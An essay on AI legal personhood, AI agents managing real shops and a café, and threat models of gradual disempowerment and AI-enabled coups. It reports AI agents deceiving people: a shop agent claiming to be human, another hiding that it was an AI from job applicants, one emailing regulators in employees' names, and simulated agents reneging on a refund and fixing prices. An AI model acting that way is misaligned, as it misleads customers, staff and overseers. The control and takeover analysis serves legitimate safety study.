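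The reply is correct, but it doesn't rebut Hoel and Aguirre's argument, which requires consciousness only for human-like personhood. They oppose company-like status for AI systems because of the loss of human control. A consciousness test is therefore irrelevant to whether an AI-run company can lease a van, but it matters a great deal if somebody claims that deleting a model is homicide.

Some critics see the comparison with companies as a reason against making AI systems legal persons. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights to. They think the nearest legal analogy is corporate rights, which in their view have mostly served to weaken workers, consumers and voters.

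Other philosophers propose tests for human-like personhood that don't require consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who defined a person, for political purposes, as someone with two abilities: a sense of justice, and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes life worthwhile that they can pursue and revise. An AI system might have both without feeling anything, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current systems have neither. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness as the criteria, and finds the evidence about today's systems inconclusive.

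The lawyers in the New York chimpanzee litigation offered a similar list of traits, but lost because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ehrett observes that language models seem to have many of those traits, and he wants courts to treat AI systems as tools to avoid concluding that they are persons. The court's reason may not help him much, because an AI agent can read a statute and follow it, which no chimpanzee can do. It is far less certain that an agent can suffer, so a test based on duties might recognize a machine that feels nothing as a person and reject an animal that can suffer.

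Schwitzgebel calls an AI system's personhood "debatable" if it is reasonable to think that the system might be a person and also reasonable to think that it might fall far short of being one. His *Full Rights Dilemma* (2023) describes the choice people then face. If they give such systems full rights, they may sacrifice human interests, even lives, for things that have no interests, but if they refuse, they may be enslaving and killing persons.

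Copying makes both mistakes larger. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a model and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being a person. Because the copies are alike, there is a 99 percent chance that none is a person and a 1 percent chance that all ten million are, rather than a mix in which about 100,000 are. Insurance and averages don't help with an all-or-nothing risk like this.

Schwitzgebel would prefer to avoid building systems whose status is so unclear. Hoel's latest paper proposes ways to design systems that almost no theory of consciousness could apply to, for instance by making a network more like a lookup table or by breaking up whatever might unify its experience. The systems would then have good grounds to believe that they were not conscious, and so no selfish reason to resist being switched off. Hoel concedes that if humans were wrong about such a design, the AI systems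 would be wrong too. They would then sincerely deny that anyone was harming them, and their owners would have no reason to check.

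## What would an AI system need in order to lead or last inside human institutions?

An AI system leads an institution if people carry out its decisions. It lasts if it keeps operating after its makers or owners stop maintaining it. A system can do either without the other. A forgotten program that renews a web address every year might outlast the company that set it up without directing anyone. But an AI manager might direct three shop assistants and be shut down when its makers end the experiment.

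Both depend on six conditions, and somebody can withdraw nearly all of them.

| Condition | To lead | To last | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence over long tasks | Decisions good enough that people keep following them | No fatal mistakes, with nobody there to repair them | Nobody directly, though a developer can change the model |
| Income | Optional, if an owner covers the losses | Enough to pay every bill | Customers, investors and donors |
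| Computing power | Access while it is in charge | Access indefinitely | The company that rents out the servers, and often the model's developer |
| Legal identity or willing humans | People who sign for it | A legal entity, and successors for the people who leave it | Legislatures, courts, registrars and the people themselves |
| Counterparties | Suppliers and landlords who will deal with it | The same, without a trusted owner behind it | Each of them, and banks |
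| Acceptance | Staff who follow its instructions | The same, if it needs staff | Staff, and anyone who can overrule it |

An AI system can lead an institution more easily than it can last in one, because an owner who wants the system in charge can cover its losses, sign its documents and correct its mistakes. To last, the system has to do without that help or pay for it. The best evidence comes from small businesses run by AI systems with their makers still helping, so it is mainly evidence about leading.

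### A shop in an office lunchroom

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

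In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI system's instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The system legally owned nothing, and Anthropic bore the losses.

Claudius lost money during a trial that lasted about a month. According to Noor Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism, it gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because 99 percent of its customers worked for Anthropic, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15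 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

For about a day it also claimed to be human. It said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected, it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic does not say whether the profits would have covered the wages of the people who stocked the shelves or the cost of running the models. Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything.

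Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures and checklists. A second AI agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses. A company that appoints one AI agent to supervise another may get much less independent judgment than it expects.

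Some of the remaining mistakes were legal. Seymour was ready to lock in the price of a large onion delivery months ahead until an employee mentioned a 1958 statute that bans onion futures contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

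Anthropic's employees knew Claudius was an experiment and enjoyed tricking it, so it might have done better in an ordinary shop. A trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom went worse. Futurism reports that the agents there started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games. Its manager is an AI agent called Luna, which runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. They expect AI managers to become common whatever they do, and want to find out first how much autonomy is safe. They say they don't want to build a chain of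 such shops.

Luna, an AI system that runs a shop in San Francisco, chose the stock and set the opening hours. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and posted a review. Luna also interviewed job applicants, but did not always mention that it was an AI system. It told one applicant that it had no face only after she remarked that she could not see its face because its camera was off.

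The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report, and Luna had calculated that it needed to take in roughly $500 a day to break even. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. At that rate, the remaining $38,000 would have lasted less than three more months, and rent alone totals $270,000 over the full lease. The news site SFGATE found no customers when it visited in September, according to its report, which is linked in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

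Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it took in 44,000 kronor in revenue in two weeks. Its costs were much larger. By the time of Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the money Mona managed had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 in under three months. Some of that drop must have been start-up spending, since the period began a month before the café opened.

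Mona had trouble with the physical side of the business. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. An official who granted a permit because of such an email would have been relying on an employee who hadn't sent it.

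Neither business was compared with a similar one run by a person. Many new boutiques and cafés lose money in their first months, and a human manager with Luna's rent might have lost $62,000 as well. Publicity probably also brought in customers an ordinary shop would not have had. *On Running a Real Business*, a text written in the voice of the shop's AI manager, says, "The novelty brings people in once." The losses are therefore weak evidence that AI managers are worse than people at making money. The mistakes with the eggs, the forgotten rules and the emails are better evidence, because few human managers would make them.

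### Do the employees do what it tells them?

Luna's staff generally do. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, according to Entrepreneur. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close because no staff were left. It posted one employee's salary in a public chat channel and sent messages late at night. Rivera also said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

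A manager who never refuses anything is easy to follow, so this is a mild test of its authority. Dismissing someone is a harder test. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna recommended dismissing an employee in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

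Luna leads on prices and stock but only advises on dismissals, and its makers chose when it gave that advice. They have good reason for this, because Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the software alone. But the guarantee also makes it hard to tell whether employees accept an AI manager or simply trust the company behind it.

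Calling an AI system a colleague doesn't give it authority. MIT IDE, a digital economy research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23 percent said their company lists AI agents on its organisation charts, but those listings don't show who can overrule the agents.

### A simulated year, and METR's sixteen hours

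Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test built by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

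TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports early 2026 results of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is about 13 percent of the human estimate. In a later contest between rival machines, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the machines were competing.

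The failures in these simulations were quite different from Luna's. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In the later contest, models that could email each other began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing can be a crime for a real company. Models may behave differently when no real customer loses anything, but the results suggest that instructions to maximise profit can replace excessive kindness with dishonesty and collusion, which are worse faults.

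METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures competence by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first office shop, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's later results were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough.

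In January METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that a stricter horizon, which requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time, doubled about every four months. At either rate, a weakness that seems decisive now may disappear within a year.

A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be left alone for 16 hours. It describes a coin toss on one task of that length, and the tasks are mostly software problems with a clear right answer. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the results roughly fit a constant rate of failure. On that assumption, the chance of finishing a task that takes a human *t* hours is

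0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. With *h* at 16 hours, the agent completes a 40-hour task about 18 percent of the time and a 160-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. It could complete 99 percent of tasks only if they took a human less than about 14 minutes.

Running a shop is more forgiving than this, because it consists of thousands of short tasks and most mistakes cost a few dollars, so an agent does not have to go a year without making one. An agent's rate of unrecoverable mistakes, such as spending the rent money, matters more, and METR's tests do not measure it. The shops provide a little evidence about that rate, but people there corrected many of the mistakes before they could do more damage.

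### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI agent outlasts its owner. Somebody builds the agent to look for funding and pay for its own servers. The owner dies, the agent keeps running for years, and then it harms someone. The victim can't find a responsible person. If volunteers around the world wrote the code, none of them is an obvious defendant either.

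Ordinary law would rarely treat this agent as ownerless. Its code, equipment and money belong to somebody, and when the owner dies they pass to his heirs, or to the state if he has none. An executor who discovers the agent can have it shut down. If she knowingly leaves it running, anyone it then harms could argue that she was careless. The main difficulty is that the heirs may not know the agent exists, and a victim may be unable to trace it to the dead man. Leibo and colleagues also include systems whose owner nobody can identify, and that seems the more likely problem.

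The agent would also need to stay in business. Suppose it sells translations for $3,000 a month and pays $2,000 for computing. It has saved $12,000 when a competitor with a newer model halves the going price. Its income falls to $1,500, it loses $500 a month, and in two years it can no longer pay for its servers. A human owner would have switched to the newer model. Anthropic's office shop changed models at least twice within a year, and people made each change.

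Suppliers can end the business sooner. A company that rents out servers can close the account of a customer who stops paying or breaks its terms, and banks have their own identity checks. Developers usually retire the models they host after a few years, though they cannot recall a model released for download. OpenAI cut off the chatbot in Cheyenne's mayoral race before the campaign ended. If that happened to an agent without an owner, nobody would be there to complain or find a replacement.

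In its account of the first office shop, Anthropic predicted "a striking new actor in economic and political life" if an AI system could support itself financially and upgrade itself without help. The case that Leibo and colleagues describe carries a more ordinary danger, which is that an agent able to sign contracts may keep following instructions that no longer make sense because nobody updates it.

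### Companies, foundations and purpose trusts

Several legal arrangements already outlive the people who create them. A company normally has no expiry date, and its shares pass to new owners when their holders die. A foundation is a fund with a stated purpose and a board, and in many European countries it is a legal person without owners. Jakob Fugger, a German banker, endowed a housing settlement for the poor of Augsburg in 1521, and his foundation still runs it.

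Trusts, in which a trustee owns property for someone else's benefit, ordinarily need beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. An AI system cannot be a beneficiary because it is not a legal person. A purpose trust serves an aim rather than beneficiaries. English law traditionally allows these for charity and for a few small matters, such as looking after a grave. Many American states allow non-charitable purpose trusts more broadly, for up to 21 years, and some, including Delaware, set no such limit. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting shares into a purpose trust.

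A founder could try to use such a trust to keep an AI system running. If the servers cost $2,000 a month and the trustee can safely spend 4 percent of the fund each year, she would need to leave about $600,000. The system would need no income of its own. No court appears to have considered a trust like this, and a judge might reject the purpose as too vague or wasteful.

But the trustee would own the money and could pay for a different system if the terms allowed. So the AI system might last for decades without leading anything. All of these arrangements survive by replacing people. If a trustee dies, a court can appoint another, and a foundation's rules say who fills a vacancy on its board. The Augsburg housing has lasted through an unbroken succession of administrators.

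The law also has routine ways of ending them:

- In Britain, the registrar can strike off a company that seems to have stopped doing business, after sending letters and publishing a notice. Whatever the company still owns goes to the Crown.
- Delaware cancels an LLC that has not paid its annual tax for three years.
- Creditors can ask a court to wind up a company that cannot pay its debts.
- German authorities can dissolve a foundation if its purpose has become impossible or it endangers the common good.
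- An American court can take money out of a purpose trust that has more than its purpose requires.

Most of these rules catch neglect or failure. A registrar notices missing forms and unpaid taxes. An AI-run company that filed and paid on time would give the registrar no reason to ask whether any human was still involved. Creditors act only when they are owed money. A legislature that wanted to know which companies had no attentive human left would have to require someone to report regularly whether one remained, with penalties for false answers.

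### Which conditions were met in late 2026?

Finding willing humans was the easiest condition to meet. Andon Labs signed leases and employed staff for its agents. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. No AI system had its own legal identity, and neither the Delaware nor the Argentine draft would provide one.

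Painters, suppliers and job applicants also dealt with AI agents, some without knowing it at first. But a company with money and a name backed every deal, so these cases do not show that a landlord would rent a shop to an agent without such backing. The evidence that staff accept AI managers comes from only a handful of employees with guaranteed pay, and no trial has tested whether a large workforce would keep following an AI manager during a pay cut.

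The AI systems were competent enough to make everyday decisions about stock and prices, but not to work unsupervised for months. The shops are better evidence on this question than METR's time horizons because they include forgetful managers, bad suppliers and customers who lie. The shop evidence is slightly out of date, though, because Luna launched on a mid-priced model and stronger models came out while the shop was open.

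AI systems failed most clearly at earning income. The second phase of Anthropic's office shop came closest to succeeding, with free premises and people to stock the shelves. The boutique and the café spent most of their starting money within months. Manfred, the agent that reportedly had its own company and bank account, could not yet trade when its makers announced it. The systems had computing power only while somebody paid for it and the supplier agreed to provide it.

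Some AI systems therefore led in small businesses in late 2026, within limits that their makers set. There is no confirmed public case of one that lasted after its owners lost interest. That is only weak evidence that none has, since an agent with no owner would have nobody to announce it. The losses are stronger evidence, because these agents ran short of money even with people helping them.

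## How does this differ from AI replacing human institutions?

An AI system can make nearly every decision in a company or a ministry without replacing the institution, as long as people can still correct the system. Replacement means human institutions stop deciding anything, whether or not their outward forms survive. A parliament could keep meeting and voting after its members had lost any real say over the country's laws.

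An institution that uses AI systems could end up in one of three conditions:

- **Correctable:** AI systems may do most of the work, but people can overrule, change or dismiss them.
- **Hollow:** the institution keeps its name and procedures, but people have lost influence over what it does.
- **Abolished:** the institution no longer exists, or whoever holds power ignores it.

The British monarchy is an example of hollowing out. Every bill needs royal assent, and the tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708, and the king doesn't decide how to spend the taxes. Most people are glad of this because the power went to an elected parliament. Hollowing out is alarming when the power moves beyond the public's control.

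### Four tests

| Test | Correctable | Hollow | Abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the decision-maker? | People who could manage without it | People who have the power on paper but couldn't manage without it | Nobody within the old rules |
| Whose work or consent does the institution need? | Staff, customers, taxpayers or voters | A few people's signatures | Nobody's |
| Do those in charge obey court orders? | Yes, even unwelcome ones | Often, though the courts may be hollow too | No |
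| Who benefits? | Roughly the people it is meant to serve | Increasingly someone or something else | Whoever took over |

No single test can show whether AI has replaced a human institution. Corrupt ministries served the wrong people long before AI, so poor service doesn't show that software has taken over. An AI system might also treat people well for years even though nobody could stop it if it changed, so good treatment doesn't prove safety. Obedience to courts is weak evidence of human control if judges sign whatever an AI system drafts.

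The removal test is whether the institution could open tomorrow if somebody switched the AI system off tonight. It is the most useful test, provided that it covers more than the institution's formal rules.

### A shop and a ministry

People can still correct Andon Market, the San Francisco shop managed by the AI agent Luna. Andon Labs can replace Luna or close the shop, and it legally employs the staff, who can resign. A court order about the shop would bind a company run by people. The staff receive wages, while Andon Labs gets its research and bears the losses.

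Suppose instead that the shop made money, robots stacked the shelves, and the founders had used one of Bayern's methods to leave no human in control. Nobody inside the company could then dismiss Luna. But customers could shop elsewhere, a judge could order the sale of the stock, and the state could try to dissolve the company, because the legal system around it would still work. The danger is much greater if no humans control the courts and registries either.

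A ministry can also lose the ability to do its own work without any change in the law. Suppose Albania's virtual minister, Diella, eventually assesses every public tender. At first, the government could withdraw the software within a week, because the officials who used to do this work are still there. Ten years later they have retired, and nobody left has ever assessed a tender. Withdrawing the software would now stop the state from buying anything for months, even though a human official still signs each award, as the Constitutional Court's principles require.

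The government could guard against this by running the ministry without the software for one week a year. That would be slow and annoying, but it would show whether anyone could still do the job. The test matters more for a ministry than for a shop because citizens can't switch to another government without emigrating.

### Would AI systems have a reason to keep human law?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about whether they and robots accept the same law than about whether they share the same values. He asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would want a place where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence. Few would seek out stupid and sickly inhabitants or study surveys of their values.

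On this view, people should want AI systems that are capable and law-abiding. People and AI systems can trade with each other while the systems are not vastly more capable. Once they are, people would be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. They would have little to sell, so they would depend on their neighbours to respect their property.

Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if AI systems "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. He doesn't explain why this would protect humans, but one reason could be that AI systems would depend on the same legal protections. For example, a million AI-run companies might have their warehouses in the same land register as people's houses. If some of the companies seized the houses, the others would have reason to doubt that the register still protected their warehouses. Unlike the argument from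 gains from trade, this one could work even when people have nothing to sell.

It would fail once AI systems could settle their dealings without human courts. Copies of one model might trust each other, or AI systems might inspect each other's code and put up collateral that a program releases automatically. Human courts would then mainly protect humans, and AI systems would lose little by ignoring them.

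The argument also fails if the law can treat one group's property differently without making everyone else's less secure. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title to land directly from Native American tribes. The ruling made settlers' titles from the government more secure. The law could distinguish humans from AI systems at least as easily.

People could also lose out lawfully. Hanson notes that immigrants might vote to overturn the laws that help the natives prosper. Even without a vote, AI-run companies could bid up the price of land and electricity until a person's pension no longer covered the rent.

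Another objection, from a reader of Hanson's post, is that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they could presumably give them other good values as well. An AI system that wanted people to do well would be better than one that merely respected their property. But people disagree more about values than about theft, so obedience to the law may be an easier goal, and it is a reasonable minimum.

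### How institutions could stop needing people

Hanson's pensioners depend on a state that keeps enforcing their rights. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why it might stop. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. The process they describe has no moment of takeover, and no AI system has to be seeking power:

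1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, including management and government.
2. Companies that keep people in those jobs lose business to companies that don't. States feel similar pressure from rival states.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI-run production. They also need fewer human soldiers and officials.
4. Strikes, resignations and refusals to cooperate lose their force. Elections may continue, but governments have less to fear from ignoring the voters.
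5. AI systems produce more of the culture. Ideas that harm people used to hold back the societies that adopted them, because those societies needed healthy workers. That check weakens.
6. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, but the companies that gain from replacing people can spend their profits on lobbying against it.

A rough calculation shows why the third and fourth steps matter. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year in taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it about $6.7 billion, so it has good reason to negotiate. If wage taxes have fallen to $5 billion a year, the same strike costs it about $0.4 billion.

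States that live off oil are the nearest existing comparison. Many of them depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway, which puts much of its oil money into a public fund, is an important exception, but it was a democracy with strong institutions long before it found oil in 1969. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives make a large difference.

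### Who would own everything?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He describes these notes as very rough. His main objection is that humans would still own the capital. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from newly built computers may push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax those wages heavily.

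He asks why AI systems would ever come to own capital. Competition alone doesn't seem to require it, because a person can let her AI systems make as much money as possible, without supervising them, and still keep the profits.

He also doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended. Those leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned systems might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

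Part of this objection is hard to answer, because a world in which a few shareholders own everything is still run by humans, even if it is bad for almost everyone. But ownership is a weaker protection than Davidson suggests, because it lasts only while a state enforces it. Someone who lives on dividends can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. The owner of a fortune managed by AI systems may also end up with almost no say over it.

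British kings lost their power while keeping their titles, but they noticed, and people who lose that much power usually resist. Parliament fought Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether keeping humans in charge is a cost that a company pays once or every year. Take two equal competitors, only one of which insists on human control:

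| Cost of keeping humans in charge | Its size after 50 years, compared with its rival |
|---|---|
| 10 percent, once | 90 percent |
| 1 percent every year | 61 percent |
| 10 percent every year | 0.5 percent |

If AI systems are well aligned, the cautious company can let them run the business at full speed and keep only the right to decide what happens to the profits. Its cost is then small or paid only once. If people can't quite trust the systems and have to keep checking their work, the cost recurs every year and the careless company wins. So Davidson is right that the argument is much stronger when alignment is incomplete. This offers limited reassurance, because nobody has yet shown how to make alignment reliable. He replies that partial alignment may not last, since millions of AI systems could work on fixing it. But then the most important work would depend on the honesty of systems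 that people only half trust.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection that scenarios of this type include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. For example, societies interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

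Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology itself does. He calls this a "social singularity". This would resemble a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

Some evidence supports Jedlička. Four American states have passed exclusion laws although no AI system was close to becoming a legal person, and Argentina's government retreated on automated companies before anyone could register one. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one part of society spills into the others. Jedlička could more fairly criticise them for leaving little room for successful resistance than for failing to consider it at all.

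When people object matters more than whether they do. Davidson suggests that society could deal with the problem as it emerges, when everyone will understand it better. That works if people act while employers and governments still need them. Acting in time would be difficult in the procurement ministry, because the evidence that it has become hollow is clearest after the last experienced official has left.

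A commenter on the essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system accepts correction from people, including being changed or switched off. This would help a great deal with the removal test, but it doesn't settle which people the system obeys, so a perfectly corrigible system in a ministry might obey just one person.

### A few people and many obedient machines

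*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes scenarios in which a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company uses AI systems to take power, rather than the systems taking it for themselves.

Anyone attempting a coup has always needed other people, and other people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The report describes three ways in which this could happen:

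- A leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, and not to the law.
- Somebody at an AI company secretly trains a loyalty into its models, which governments and armies then adopt without knowing.
- A small group has sole access to much more capable systems than anyone else, and uses them to plan, hack or design weapons.

The report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any one person sole control of the most powerful systems. These rules need to cover a company's own executives and military customers, who are best placed to get around them.

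The four tests give different results here than for gradual disempowerment. Only one person, or a handful, can remove the decision-maker. The new rulers need hardly anyone's work or consent, obey courts only when it suits them, and take most of the benefits. They might abolish parliament or keep it for show. Either way, anyone applying the tests has to ask *which* humans are in control, since checking only that some human is in control would miss this case.

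An AI-enabled coup could also lead to AI systems acting for themselves. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a person who seizes power this way has to trust the systems he uses and can't easily have other people watch them. If the systems turn out to be misaligned, he has removed everyone who might have stopped them, and they might then take power from him.

### Does legal standing make replacement more likely?

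The argument that the two differ starts from Davidson's question about how AI systems would come to own capital. If they had property rights, wealth could pass lawfully from humans to AI systems. Harari worries about software that can own companies for the same reason.

How fast this would happen depends on growth and taxes. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything, while people's wealth grows by 4 percent a year after spending.

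| Yearly growth of AI systems' wealth | Time until they own half of everything |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | About 21 years |
| 10 percent | About 82 years |
| 10 percent, with half taken in tax | About 480 years |

A tax could make a large difference, even before the government distributes the money. But it works only while the state is willing to collect it, and a state that relied on AI-run companies for nearly all its revenue might hesitate to upset them. The most important test is whether an AI system that performs badly can be removed, and legal rights could also make that harder.

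There is a good case for the opposite answer. None of the steps in gradual disempowerment requires an AI system to be a legal person. AI systems could make a ministry's decisions while a human signs every document, and an exclusion law would not prevent this. Refusing AI systems any legal standing might even encourage people to use human proxies, who hide where decisions are made. A registered entity with its own assets is easier to see, tax, sue and close down. If AI systems had their own property, Hanson's reason for keeping the law would apply to them directly, at least while they still needed human courts.

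These answers are about different parts of legal standing. Registration, a duty to keep records and liability for harm all help people to correct an AI system. The power to accumulate wealth without a human owner could let it escape correction, but a legislature can grant the first three without granting this power. Letting AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the law is a gamble, because they could become wealthy enough to influence the law before that stake changes their behaviour. At 30 percent growth, a legislature would have about two decades to learn which happens first.

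Giving AI systems legal standing would do less to prevent a coup than giving them a duty to refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A would-be dictator wants tools that obey him, so he has no use for AI systems with rights. He would be more troubled if the AI systems used by the army and the civil service had that duty, which doesn't depend on legal personhood.
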